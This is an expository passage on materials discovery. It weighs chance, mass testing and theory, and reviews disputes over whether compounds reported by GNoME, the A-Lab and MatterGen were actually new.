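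Cheetham and colleagues put much of their hope in searchable databases of known compounds. A database is most useful once somebody knows which property to search for, so it could have saved time only after a use for the compound appeared. That period was at most four of the 22 years for lithium cobalt oxide, about twenty years for titanium niobium oxide and, counting from the dye-sensitised cell, about eighteen for the lead iodide. The database must also include the right property. One that listed only crystal structures would have given Miyasaka's group no information about colour, and one that listed known superconductors would have had no entry for magnesium diboride.

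If every laboratory that made a new conducting compound had routinely measured its resistance or magnetism down to 4 K, the French group would probably have found superconductivity in the copper oxides before Bednorz and Müller, and somebody would have found it in magnesium diboride in the 1950s. But testing every compound would have taken a long time. Chemists have made hundreds of thousands of compounds with known structures. One magnetometer testing ten samples a day would need about 55 years to test 200,000 of them, not counting the time to make them again, and it would test for only one kind of property.

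After Akimitsu's announcement, some groups began testing every black powder they could find. *Review of superconducting properties of MgB2* lists several superconductors that followed, including tantalum diboride at 9.5 K and a beryllium boride at 0.7 K, both far below the 39 K of MgB2.

Neither a database nor a repeated measurement would have helped much with C60. A database would have stored the Exxon spectrum, including the extra 20% in the C60 peak, among many other uneven spectra. Repeating the measurement under the same conditions would have produced the same modest peak. Somebody still had to wonder why the peak was higher and change the helium flow.

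## How much of materials discovery came from chance, mass testing and theory?

Cheetham and colleagues call serendipity extremely rare and give two materials as examples, one of which is C60. Albu Mustaf, Sajilesh and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Guided Discovery of Kagome Superconductors YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2*, take nearly the opposite view of superconductors, writing that serendipity has been the main way of finding new ones for a century. Hosono and colleagues hold that most breakthrough materials of any kind were found by chance during concentrated research. They all know much the same history, so a good part of the disagreement must come from what they mean by serendipity.

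### One history, two definitions

Cheetham and colleagues sort breakthroughs into three pathways. Most often, someone finds a use for a compound that chemists had already made out of curiosity or for another purpose. In other cases, chemists apply design principles from earlier successes to a well-defined need, or scientists come across a material while looking for something entirely different and recognize its significance.

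Teflon is their clearest case of serendipity. In the 1930s Roy Plunkett, a DuPont chemist working on refrigerants, stored a large amount of tetrafluoroethylene gas in a metal cylinder. Months later the cylinder had no pressure, yet it had lost no weight. The unchanged weight gave Plunkett and a co-worker a reason to cut it open, because it showed that the gas had not leaked out. Inside, the gas had polymerised into a white, waxy solid that no common solvent would dissolve.

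Albu Mustaf and colleagues list the copper oxides, the iron-based compounds, the nickel oxides, the organic superconductors and magnesium diboride as accidental discoveries, by which they seem to mean only that no theory had predicted them. Plunkett's polymer would qualify under that definition, but so would any unpredicted material found through a long and deliberate search.

| Discovery | If serendipity means that no theory predicted it | By the three pathways | Was the discoverer looking for such a material? |
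|---|---|---|---|
| Copper-oxide superconductors | Serendipity | Known compound | Yes |
| Iron-based superconductors | Serendipity | Known compound | No |
| Magnesium diboride | Serendipity | Known compound | Yes |
| Organic superconductors | Serendipity | Design | Yes |
| Teflon | Serendipity | Serendipity | No |

Chemists had made the copper oxides, the iron compounds and magnesium diboride years before anyone found that they superconduct, so all three count as known compounds under the criteria of Cheetham and colleagues. The two groups could agree on every fact about these materials and still label them differently.

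There is real disagreement over whether the organic superconductors were designed. Cheetham and colleagues count tetrathiafulvalene (TTF), a molecule that gives up electrons easily, as a designed material because chemists made it specifically for its electrical properties. It led to the first organic metal, and its derivatives later gave the first organic superconductors. Fred Wudl, a co-author, worked on TTF himself around 1970, so he knows the history well but also has a stake in it. It is fair to say that chemists designed the molecule to conduct, but nobody had calculated that a salt of one of its selenium-containing relatives would superconduct. Experimenters found that it did in 1980, at about 1 K and under some 12,000 atmospheres of pressure.

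Both ways of sorting discoveries obscure how chance contributed. Calling every unpredicted material serendipitous groups Bednorz and Müller's three-year search with Plunkett's accidental discovery of Teflon. Under the strict definition, only Teflon and the iron compounds count as serendipitous, while the copper oxides and magnesium diboride are Mertonian in Yaqub's terms. Classifying a discovery as a "known compound" explains how the compound came to exist, but not why somebody finally measured the right property. Chance can be as important in reusing an old compound as in making a new one. For example, Akimitsu's student measured magnesium diboride because it had formed unintentionally in a sample that also contained titanium.

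### Attempts to count

In 1996 Juan Miguel Campanario counted how often scientists reported chance in their most influential work. He read 205 commentaries in which researchers described how their papers, among the 400 most cited in recent science, came about. According to McCay-Peet and Wells (2017), 17 commentaries, or 8.3%, reported chance or luck in the research, although only one or two per cent of such commentaries use the word "serendipity". With a sample of 205, random variation alone gives a range of about 5% to 13%. Campanario also checked the original papers behind those 17 commentaries. Only five explained the accident or gave enough hints to reconstruct it, so a count based on research papers would have missed most of the cases. Citations are also an imperfect guide to discovery, since many of the most-cited papers describe laboratory methods.

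*Tales of the Unexpected* (Herbert, Plume and colleagues, 2022), published through Elsevier, reports a 2016 survey of more than 3,000 researchers that put the rate of serendipity at 17%. Ross and colleagues cite this figure alongside Campanario's and one of 33% from a paper on anticancer drugs. A survey like this relies on the memories of thousands of people, who may define serendipity differently.

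Krauss (2026), in *Predictable serendipity*, examined more than 750 major discoveries. According to *Serendipity Revisited* (2026), a blog post on the study, these include all 533 discoveries that won Nobel Prizes from 1901 to 2022, and others from textbooks and lists of great scientists. About one in six had a reported serendipitous moment. Krauss argues that chance explains less than it seems to, because such moments tend to come soon after somebody first uses a powerful new tool. X-rays, for example, were discovered with a discharge tube, and other people with the same kind of tube could have found them too.

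This argument fits C60 well, because the groups at Exxon and Rice both detected the molecule with the same new kind of apparatus. But it fits superconductors badly, because physicists had long been able to detect them. In Zurich and Tokyo, the sample was new, or at least the decision to cool it was.

*Unexpectedness in medical research* (2024) compared the research categories of papers with those of the grants that funded them, so its results do not depend on anyone's memory. It used machine learning to categorize over 1.2 million papers from more than 90,000 US National Institutes of Health grants. About 70% of the papers had at least one category that their grant lacked, and on average 40% of a paper's categories were missing from its grant. But a cancer grant that leads to a paper on diabetes may not have surprised anyone, and classification errors would tend to add mismatched categories.

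| What the figure measures | Sample | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Commentaries that use the word "serendipity" | Highly cited papers | 1–2% |
| Commentaries that report chance or luck | 205 highly cited papers | 8.3% |
| Researchers' answers to a survey | More than 3,000 people | 17% |
| Discoveries with a reported serendipitous moment | More than 750 major discoveries | About 1 in 6 |
| Papers with a topic outside their grant | 1.2 million medical papers | 70% |

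Much of this spread probably comes from differing definitions of serendipity. The historian Lorraine Daston told the Swiss research magazine Horizons that scientific serendipity mostly depends on a mind sharpened to notice every relevant hint, which would make it very common. Telmo Pievani, a philosopher of science, is more interested in "strong serendipity", in which chance and shrewdness lead people to something they did not know they were looking for. Plunkett's discovery would count as serendipity under either definition, but Bednorz's would count only under Daston's.

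None of these samples covers materials alone. The closest figure comes from Päivi Törmä, a physicist at Aalto University and a co-author of Albu Mustaf, who estimated in June 2026 that theorists had predicted about 20 of the more than 7,000 known superconductors, or roughly 0.3%. The other 99.7% can't all be credited to chance, because they include every compound that somebody made by taking a known family of superconductors and swapping one element for a neighbour in the periodic table. The estimate also covers more than a century, and accurate calculations became common only after 2001, so theory's share of recent discoveries could be a good deal higher.

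### Hindsight, good stories and missing failures

Pievani warns that hindsight can make the steps that led to a chance discovery look necessary, so people conclude that it was "in the air". Nobody can rerun history to check, or count the other routes that might have led to the same discovery. Bednorz and Müller's Nobel lecture makes their own discovery look somewhat inevitable in this way.

Popular accounts probably exaggerate the role of accidents, because a sawn-open gas cylinder makes a better story than eighty compounds that had no effect. Research papers, as Campanario found, mostly leave accidents out. These two biases can't be offset against each other to correct the record.

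A more basic problem is that nobody counts the accidents that lead to no discovery. Suppose a laboratory makes 10,000 planned samples, of which 10 lead to discoveries, and has 1,000 accidents, of which 2 do. Accidents then account for 2 of the 12 discoveries, or one in six, and an accident is twice as likely as a planned sample to lead to a discovery. If the laboratory had 10,000 accidents and the same 2 discoveries from them, the share would still be one in six, but an accident would be only a fifth as likely as a planned sample to lead to a discovery. Krauss's figure of one in six fits both cases, so a research manager cannot use it to decide whether to encourage accidents or prevent them.

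Mass testing has left a better record, because people who set out to test thousands of things usually keep a list.

### Mittasch's ammonia catalysts

In 1909 the chemist Fritz Haber showed that nitrogen and hydrogen would combine into ammonia (N2 + 3H2 → 2NH3) at a useful rate under high pressure if they passed over osmium or uranium. Osmium was too scarce for a factory, and traces of oxygen and water spoiled uranium too easily. The German company BASF assigned Alwin Mittasch to find a better catalyst, but he had no theory to predict which solid would work.

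Mittasch's group ran many small high-pressure reactors side by side, using interchangeable cartridges that each held about two grams of catalyst. By early 1912 the group had done roughly 6,500 tests on 2,500 substances. The decisive hint came in November 1909, when a piece of magnetite, an iron ore, from Gällivare in Sweden worked far better than other samples of iron, including purer ones. Mittasch suspected that something in the ore was helping, so his group added possible impurities to pure iron, one at a time and then in combination. They arrived at iron with a few per cent of aluminium oxide and a little potassium and calcium, and ammonia plants still use very similar catalysts.

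Mittasch found the recipe without needing to know why it worked. Later research showed that the aluminium oxide keeps the tiny iron grains from growing together and losing surface area. The potassium passes electrons to the iron, which helps the iron weaken the strong bond between the two atoms in a nitrogen molecule.

Mittasch's search for a catalyst had advantages that a search for superconductors lacks. The samples were tested in a small-scale version of the application itself, so a good result was very likely to be relevant. Catalytic activity also varies by degree, so a slightly better sample shows which changes to pursue, whereas a compound that would superconduct with 5% more of some dopant may give no sign of it. Even so, one of the best leads was a lump of natural ore rather than a designed sample, although Mittasch was looking for exactly the activity it showed.

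### A thousand candidates in Japan

Hosono's project is the best-documented mass search for superconductors. From March 2010 to March 2014, more than 40 researchers in four groups tested over 1,000 materials. That is about six materials per researcher per year, a far slower pace than Mittasch's, because the chemists had to work out how to make each one. They chose every material based on experience, so the search was guided trial and error rather than a random sample of compounds.

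The project mainly sought a new superconductor with a Tc above 77 K, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen. It did not find one, and its best materials reached 56 to 58 K. If the thousand candidates had been independent and equally likely to succeed, zero successes would mean that the chance per candidate was probably below 0.3%. Many belonged to the same families, so they were not independent, and the true figure is even less certain.

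The review gives inconsistent numbers for superconductors of any Tc. It puts the success rate at about 3%, or about 30 of 1,000 materials, which matches the "several tens" of new superconductors in its abstract. Elsewhere it reports over 100 new superconductors, which would be about 10%. Hosono and colleagues do not reconcile the figures. The lower number may count only new parent compounds and the higher one may also include doped versions, since the project included much doping work, such as using hydrogen as a new dopant in the iron compounds. The numbers support only a range of 3% to 10%. Törmä's count of 7,000 known superconductors also depends on what counts as one material.

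The review also lists about 700 materials that did not superconduct. According to Hosono and colleagues, no journal in the field had published such a record before. The list can save other laboratories from repeating the work, but a material on it might still superconduct if doped. Undoped LaFeAsO would have counted as a failure, for example, although doping it produced Hosono's 26 K superconductor.

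Hosono had expected by-products and gave the project the motto "All or something". The authors consider the most remarkable result to be a catalyst for making ammonia, based on an oxide of calcium and aluminium, 12CaO·7Al2O3. Cages in the oxide's crystal structure normally hold extra oxygen ions. In 2003, Hosono's group had learned to replace these ions with loose electrons, which turns the oxide into an electride, and in 2007 it found that the electride becomes superconducting at temperatures well below 1 K. In the catalyst, the electride supports ruthenium and passes electrons to it, which weakens the bond in nitrogen, much as potassium does in Mittasch's iron catalyst. Other by-products included SrGeO3, a transparent conductor, and LiOsO3, a metal that undergoes a type of structural change that physicists associate with insulators.

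The catalyst was a bonus but hardly an accident, since one of the project's five official targets was related materials with outstanding functions, and Hosono had brought in outside groups to work on catalysis with the electride. Cheetham and colleagues could fairly classify it as a new use for a known compound. The project shows more convincingly that people who know a material well and are free to change the question can get something out of a search that misses its main target.

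### Combinatorial synthesis

If making samples one by one was the bottleneck, the obvious remedy was to make thousands at once. In 1995 a group in Berkeley, California, deposited thin layers of oxides and carbonates on a flat plate through a series of masks. Each mask left half of the plate exposed, in a different pattern, so each layer doubled the number of combinations. Seven ingredients gave 2⁷, or 128, squares, each with a different combination. After heating the plate, the group measured the squares and identified superconductors from two copper-oxide families. Both families were already known, so the experiment tested the method rather than producing a discovery.

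Companies such as Symyx in California and HTE in Germany took the approach further. In 1998 Symyx researchers reported an unusual blue-white phosphor, Sr2CeO4, from a library of more than 25,000 samples. But Cheetham and colleagues see little impact from combinatorial work on the discovery of new materials. The notable exception they give is a set of carbon dioxide-capturing candidates called metal–organic frameworks, which are porous crystals in which organic molecules link metal ions. That search used 9,600 tiny reactions and produced 25 frameworks, or one for every 384 reactions.

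Companies do not publish everything they find, so the true yield may be higher than the visible one. But there are good reasons why the true yield might also be low. A library of 25,000 samples covers only about 0.02% of the 133 million four-element mixtures in a grid with steps of one tenth, so somebody still has to choose the right elements. Making samples faster also does little to speed up measurement. A camera can show all at once which squares of a plate glow under ultraviolet light, but testing for superconductivity requires a refrigerator and electrical contacts on each square. A library made to look for phosphors will usually yield phosphors or nothing. The search for frameworks succeeded in a family where chemists already knew what sort of product to expect, so it was more like Mittasch's work on iron than a blind search of the periodic table.

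### ZSM-5, a zeolite made to a rule

Cheetham and colleagues cite the zeolite ZSM-5 as a striking example of design. Zeolites are porous crystals of silicon, aluminium and oxygen that the oil industry uses as catalysts. Chemists had learned to grow them around organic ions called templates, which occupy the pores while the framework forms and are burned off afterwards. Researchers at the oil company Mobil used a rather large template, tetrapropylammonium, and got ZSM-5, a new framework with much less aluminium than usual.

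The aluminium content is low because few of the large template ions that balance its charge fit in the pores. Silicon contributes four positive charges to the framework and aluminium only three, so each aluminium atom leaves one negative charge that a positive ion in the pores must balance. Large ions take up more room per charge, so fewer of them fit. The repeating unit of ZSM-5 has 96 silicon and aluminium atoms and room for four templates, each with one positive charge. If nothing else balances the charge, at most four of the 96 atoms can be aluminium, a ratio of 23 silicon atoms to one aluminium. The low aluminium content makes the crystal more stable to heat and chemicals, so it survives processes such as hydrocarbon cracking.

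Similar reasoning led to porous aluminium phosphates. Aluminium and phosphorus have charges of +3 and +5, which average to silicon's +4, and chemists already knew that one form of AlPO4 has a structure related to quartz. So they tried the template method on AlPO4 and obtained porous forms.

ZSM-5 was designed only in a loose sense. Mobil's researchers could expect a large template to give a different zeolite with less aluminium, but they could not predict its framework. The company patented the material in 1972, and crystallographers published its structure in 1978. The discovery came from trial and error guided by an unusually good rule of thumb. The rule worked because it concerned synthesis, where theory has generally been weakest, and because almost any stable new framework with pores of a useful size was worth testing as a catalyst.

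### Bismuth telluride and a yes-or-no property

Theorists predicted a property of bismuth telluride, Bi2Te3, a compound that was already known. Crystallographers had determined its structure by 1939, and engineers used it in devices that convert heat into electricity. From 2005, theorists described topological insulators, a class of materials that are insulating inside but must conduct at their surfaces. The theory called for a semiconductor with heavy atoms, in which an electron's spin interacts strongly with its motion. In 2009 theorists calculated that Bi2Te3 should be a topological insulator, and experimenters confirmed it the same year.

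A crystal like this one looks the same after inversion through a central point, and for such crystals the test is short. There are eight special values of the electrons' momentum at which each electron state has a definite parity, meaning that inversion either leaves it unchanged (+1) or reverses its sign (−1). For each of the eight, multiply the parities of the filled states, taking one from each pair of equal energy, to get δ₁ to δ₈. Then

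(−1)^ν = δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ₈

If ν is 1, the crystal is a strong topological insulator. In Bi2Te3, the heavy atoms push a state of one parity below a state of the opposite parity at just one of the eight points, which changes one sign and makes the product −1.

This makes the prediction robust, because the answer can only be 0 or 1, and an error in the calculated energies changes it only if the error is large enough to swap the two states back. Critical temperature, by contrast, depends exponentially on a quantity that is hard to calculate. It also helped that the structure and a synthesis method were already known, and that the crystal splits cleanly into layers, which gave experimenters the fresh surface they needed. The 2009 calculations also picked out Bi2Se3 and Sb2Te3 but not the closely related Sb2Se3, whose atoms are lighter.

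Cheetham and colleagues list Bi2Te3 as a known compound rather than a designed one. This is correct by their criteria, but it means that their "known compound" class includes some of theory's best successes as well as some of the luckiest measurements. Tantalum arsenide (TaAs) is a similar case. Its structure has been known since 1963, and about half a century later theorists recognised that its electrons should behave like a kind of massless particle that physicists had long sought. Experiments soon confirmed this.

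### Hydrogen under pressure

Hydrogen-rich superconductors are the most impressive case, because theorists predicted both the compounds and the property. In 1968, the physicist Neil Ashcroft argued from BCS theory that metallic hydrogen should have a high Tc because its atoms are so light. For equally stiff bonds, the Debye temperature is inversely proportional to the square root of the atomic mass, so hydrogen's would be almost ten times that of niobium, whose atoms are 93 times as heavy. Turning pure hydrogen into a metal takes enormous pressure, but Ashcroft suggested in 2004 that hydrogen-rich compounds might need less. *Epilogue* records that Zhongxian Zhao had a similar hope for these compounds in 2015.

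By then the first success had arrived, though in a compound the experimenters had not set out to test. In 2014 theorists calculated that hydrogen sulphide, H2S, should superconduct at about 80 K under some 1.6 million atmospheres. Mikhail Eremets's group in Mainz, Germany, compressed it and found signs of superconductivity near that temperature, but samples that had warmed up under pressure superconducted at up to 203 K. Part of the H2S had broken down and formed H3S, for which another group of theorists had independently and accurately predicted a Tc of 191 to 204 K.

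Lanthanum hydride, LaH10, went more directly from calculation to experiment. Theorists predicted it in 2017 with a Tc of around 280 K, and within two years experimenters measured a Tc of about 250 K. Albu Mustaf and colleagues call the hydrides a paradigm shift, and this evidence largely supports that description.

Several things made them predictable. Crystal vibrations bind the electron pairs, so the well-tested theory applies. There are only a few dozen elements to combine with hydrogen, which is a tiny search compared with the 82,160 combinations of three elements. Pressure also helps with the structure, because the stable phase is the one with the lowest value of

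H = E + PV

where E is the energy, P the pressure and V the volume. At 1.5 million atmospheres, one extra cubic ångström per atom costs about 0.95 electronvolts, far more than the energy that usually separates competing structures at ordinary pressure. Loosely packed arrangements drop out, and a computer can concentrate on the dense ones. The same pressure rules out almost any practical use.

Calculated values of Tc are less reliable at ordinary pressure and with weaker coupling. Albu Mustaf and colleagues tested a prediction for YRu3B2, in which ruthenium atoms form a flat network of triangles and hexagons called a kagome lattice. The calculated Tc was 3.37 K and the measured one was 0.81 K. Using the Debye temperature of 284 K that they derived from their measurements, the simplest BCS formula gives couplings of about 0.22 for the calculated Tc and 0.17 for the measured one, so overestimating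 the coupling by about 30% is enough to make the calculated Tc about four times the measured value.

They also made LuRu3B2, which has lutetium in place of yttrium. They had passed over it in their earlier screening because its calculated vibrations suggested that the crystal might be unstable at low temperature. It becomes superconducting at 0.95 K, a slightly higher temperature than for the compound they had selected.

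## What have computer prediction and robotic laboratories produced so far?

Albu Mustaf and colleagues chose their kagome superconductor from a list narrowed by computer, but people made and measured the samples. Since 2023, several groups have automated more of this work. In the most automated version, software proposes crystal structures, estimates their stability and picks a recipe. Robots then make a sample and record its X-ray pattern, and other software identifies the product and chooses the next attempt. Three systems made the approach famous: GNoME and MatterGen, which propose crystals, and the A-Lab, which makes them. Chemists have disputed whether the materials each system reported were new.

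### Proposing a crystal and estimating its stability

The simplest way for a program to propose a crystal is to take a known one and swap some of its elements for similar ones, as chemists do when they search by analogy. A program can also place atoms at random and let them settle into a low-energy arrangement, as Jansen's group did for Na3N, or a generative model trained on known structures can produce whole new ones. Researchers then calculate the energies of the proposed structures with density functional theory (DFT), the standard first-principles method. Because DFT is slow, they usually first discard poor candidates using a machine-learning model trained on earlier DFT results.

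A compound is stable only if its energy is lower than that of any mixture of other phases with the same overall composition. For example, suppose two imaginary elements, A and B, each have zero energy in their pure form, and their only known compound, AB, has an energy of −400 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom. On a graph of energy against the share of B, the straight lines from A to AB and from AB to B form the convex hull. Each point on a line gives the energy of a mixture of the two phases at its ends.

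| Candidate | Share of B | Its energy (meV per atom) | Hull at that composition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3B | 1/4 | −150 | −200 | 50 above the hull |
| AB3 | 3/4 | −230 | −200 | 30 below the hull, so predicted stable |
| AB3, after someone adds AB2 at −340 | 3/4 | −230 | −255 | 25 above the hull |

A3B has a lower energy than the separate elements, but it could lower its energy further by separating into A and AB. AB3 appears stable if AB2 is left out of the comparison. A prediction of stability can therefore be wrong because a competing compound is missing. It can also be wrong because of a small error in energy, since 30 meV is small compared with 400 meV but enough to change the prediction for AB3. *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark partly because a model that predicts formation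 energies well may still be poor at finding stable crystals.

### From a formula to a powder

The A-Lab is an autonomous laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) began with compounds that the Materials Project, a public database, listed as theoretical and placed on the hull or within 10 meV per atom of it. They excluded radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, along with compounds they could find in the literature, which left 432. Of these, 146 should survive in air, and the researchers picked 58 whose ingredients they could easily get.

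One model, trained on 33,343 synthesis procedures from published papers, generated up to five recipes for each target, based on the ingredients used to make the most similar known compounds. A second model predicted a suitable heating temperature. Robots weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol and ceramic balls, dried the slurry, heated it for four hours and ground the product to prepare it for an eight-minute X-ray scan.

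Layers of atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays strongly at angles that depend on the spacing between the layers, so each phase gives its own pattern of peaks. A neural network trained on simulated patterns predicted which phases were present. Software then checked the prediction by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern matches the measured one. The A-Lab counted an attempt as a success if the target made up more than half of the sample, and otherwise tried again.

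The software chose the next recipe on the assumptions that solids react two at a time and that a good route should not use up most of the available energy before the last step. The first route to CaFe2P2O9 formed two intermediate phosphates, which left only 8 meV per atom to drive the final reaction. Another set of ingredients formed CaFe3P3O13 first, which left 77 meV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%. An experienced solid-state chemist would reason in roughly the same way, but the software also used computed energies for the intermediates.

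People still loaded the powders and crucibles and cleaned the sample holders. They also took over the X-ray analysis when the automatic fit was poor.

### GNoME's 2.2 million structures

Google DeepMind's GNoME covers only the first two stages. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner, Schoenholz and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to predict the energies of candidate crystals, checked the best ones with DFT and fed the results back into training. After several rounds, they had 2.2 million structures below the hull that existed before the project. Only about 381,000 were on the new hull, because other predicted structures had displaced most of the rest, much as AB2 displaced AB3.

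Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), they found little evidence of candidates that were new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known compounds, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce to use. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to calling a compound a "material" if it had no demonstrated function.

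Google DeepMind stood by the paper and replied that other scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted crystals (736, by the paper's count). These matches are good evidence that the method can find real crystals, but the chemists who made them were not following its predictions, so GNoME did not lead to these discoveries. As for usefulness, the paper lists 528 possible lithium conductors, but these come from calculations. The criticism therefore seems right about what GNoME had delivered by then, which was a long list of candidates.

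The length of the list is also a problem. At the A-Lab's pace of 58 targets in 17 days, working through 381,000 compounds would take more than 300 years.

### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

In November 2023 Szymanski and colleagues reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of its 58 targets in 17 days, using 355 recipes. They believed nobody had made 52 of the 58 before. Most successes came from the recipes taken from the literature. The software's follow-up recipes improved the yield for nine targets, six of which had yielded none of the target at first. Eleven of the 17 failures involved reactions that were too slow. The researchers reground some of those samples by hand, heated them to higher temperatures and obtained two more targets, one of them Mg3NiO4.

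Two months later Leeman, Liu and colleagues at Princeton and University College London disputed the central claim. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), they examined all 43 products and concluded that none was a new material. They looked most closely at 36 samples in which the target supposedly made up more than half of the product, and found at least one problem in the analysis of 35 of them.

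| Problem | Samples affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The model fits the X-ray pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The fit uses a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already known | 3 |

Leeman and colleagues had to read the measurements off published graphs, and they did not call their own fits definitive. But many of their objections depend on missing or mismatched peaks, which can be seen in a graph, rather than on fine details of the fit.

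Nature published an *Author Correction* to the paper in 2026. Szymanski and colleagues withdrew one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and re-analysed the other 40 reported successes by hand. They confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive, so the result is now 36 of 57 targets. (These are not the 36 samples that Leeman and colleagues examined.) The share of recipes that worked fell from 37% to 30%.

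The correction also says that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. This is hard to reconcile with the original paper, which described a search through synthesis data from more than 24,000 publications to verify novelty. The corrected version, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, no longer has the word in its title and states that a partly disordered version of a target counts as a success.

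So the two sides are now closer than they appear from the headline numbers. Szymanski and colleagues maintain that the A-Lab usually made the intended composition, in an ordered or disordered form, but they no longer defend the claim that its products were new to science. The A-Lab is still a considerable piece of engineering. It runs about twenty solid-state syntheses a day, and nearly a third of them yield the intended product.

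### How disorder makes a known compound look new

In many crystals, two or more elements share the same set of sites at random. Mixing them lets the atoms be arranged in many more ways, which raises the entropy. If a fraction xᵢ of the sites holds element i, the entropy per site is

S = −k Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ

where k is Boltzmann's constant. Multiplying S by the temperature gives the amount by which mixing lowers the free energy. In Mg3NiO4, magnesium fills three quarters of the metal sites and nickel one quarter, so S is 0.56k. At 1,000 °C this lowers the free energy by about 62 meV per metal atom, or 31 meV per atom if the oxygen is included. An ordered arrangement has to beat the random one by roughly that much in energy to survive in the furnace.

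The databases leave out disorder. Their convex hulls apply at absolute zero, where entropy does not affect stability, and a DFT calculation must place a whole atom on every site, so it cannot directly represent a site with three-quarters magnesium occupancy. To model a disordered crystal, researchers build an ordered version, which has a different symmetry and often a larger repeating unit. A program that compares this version with a list of known crystals may label it new even if the disordered crystal is on the list.

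X-rays can often show whether the metal atoms in a sample are ordered or mixed at random. In the ordered Mg3NiO4 that the Materials Project predicts, layers whose metal atoms are all magnesium alternate with layers whose metal atoms are half magnesium and half nickel. Because neighbouring layers differ, they should produce an extra peak at an angle of about 21°. If the metals are mixed at random, all the layers are the same on average, and the X-rays they scatter at that angle cancel out. The A-Lab's pattern has no such peak.

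The sample's composition can be calculated from the diffraction peaks that do appear. The edge of the repeating cube is 4.214 ångströms long in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, and in mixtures of the two it changes almost in proportion to the nickel content. The A-Lab's sample measured 4.203, which corresponds to about 26% nickel, close to the 25% in the recipe. The synthesis had worked, but the product belonged to a series of mixed oxides that chemists had studied for years.

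Other cases are harder to judge, including five A-Lab products that were oxides of lead and antimony in which another metal replaces some of the antimony. When that metal is tin, X-ray diffraction can barely show whether the tin and antimony atoms are ordered, because tin has 50 electrons and antimony has 51. Leeman and colleagues argued that without evidence of order, one should assume the product is the disordered compound that chemists had described in the 1980s. They point out that the family includes Naples Yellow, a pigment known to the ancient Egyptians. They can't prove that the tin atoms are disordered, but anyone who announces a new compound has to show how it differs from the known one.

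### MatterGen and an oxide from 1971

Microsoft's MatterGen tries to work from a desired property to a structure, the reverse of Jansen's landscape method. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) took about 608,000 crystals, most of them known only from calculations, and gradually scrambled the elements, the positions of the atoms and the shape of the repeating cell. The model learned to undo the scrambling, so it can refine a random arrangement step by step into a plausible crystal. With further training, it can aim for a chosen property.

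Zeni and colleagues checked 1,024 of MatterGen's crystals with DFT. They counted a crystal as stable if it came within 100 meV per atom of the hull, a limit ten times looser than the A-Lab's. About 75% met that limit, but only 3% fell below the hull. They judged 61% of the generated structures to be new, and to guard against the disorder problem they compared them with 117,652 disordered crystals as well as the ordered ones.

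As a demonstration, the researchers asked for a solid that is hard to compress, with a bulk modulus of 200 gigapascals. They chose TaCr2O6 from the results, made it, and measured 169 gigapascals, about 15% below the target. They reported that tantalum and chromium had mixed on the same sites in the sample.

Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the sample is an oxide first reported in 1971, with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium. The two published structures look different, but when one is rotated by 90°, their atoms coincide within measurement error. The older structure was in the data set that Zeni and colleagues used to check for novelty. Juelsholt refitted their X-ray data and found that the metals were 43% tantalum and 57% chromium, a ratio between those of the old compound and the intended one. He attributes the difference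 between his result and the original fit to a setting that in effect treated the atoms as not vibrating. He acknowledges that his own figure may be inaccurate because the details of the instrument are unknown.

TaCr2O6 was new only in the narrow sense that nobody had reported its exact composition. Tantalum and chromium form a continuous series of oxides with this structure, from no tantalum up to about 65%. These all count as one phase, so MatterGen's compound belongs to a known phase. The compound from 1971 also has a measured bulk modulus of 181 gigapascals, so a good literature search would have found a material closer to the target than the one the model proposed.

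This case involves only one compound, but Zeni and colleagues made no others. Among MatterGen's other published predictions, the only known compounds Juelsholt found were some iron oxides that Zeni and colleagues had already suspected were disordered. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) treats the case as a sign that generative models in general still handle disorder poorly, even when their makers plan for it.

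### How often do database predictions come true?

The best recent test of computer predictions was done without robots. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) chose 34 three-element compounds that at least one of three large databases listed as on or near the hull, and tried to make each one by melting its elements together in an electric arc. They counted an attempt as a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before.

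Three compounds passed: GdPt2Ge, TiPt5Si and ZrPt5Si. The group also found the first structure for YCoSi3, a composition that other chemists had listed in 1974. Ten targets gave disordered versions of the prediction, and eleven separated into other phases. Three targets formed compounds that were already in the literature, as the group learned only from a more thorough search afterwards. One of them was in the main database of known crystals, but the Materials Project labelled it theoretical.

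Di Gianluca and colleagues compare their result with earlier tests. Gautier and colleagues looked for three-element compounds with 18 valence electrons per formula unit, Narayan and colleagues looked for sulphides and selenides, and Prein and colleagues took their targets from a database.

| Test | Attempted | Made | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | Ordered as predicted and not reported before |
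| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | Any of the predicted compounds |
| A-Lab, as corrected | 57 | 36 | Ordered or partly disordered, and new to the platform |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | The target, though six of the seven were already known |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 3 | Ordered as predicted and not reported before |

In the highest-scoring search, Gautier and colleagues studied a single family that chemists understood well and worked out the competing phases for each system themselves. The six products they obtained in pure form lay at least 130 meV per atom below the hull. In the Florida experiment, the targets that formed typically lay about a fifth as far below it. That margin is close to the 31 meV that random mixing contributes in Mg3NiO4, so it is not surprising that the products were often disordered.

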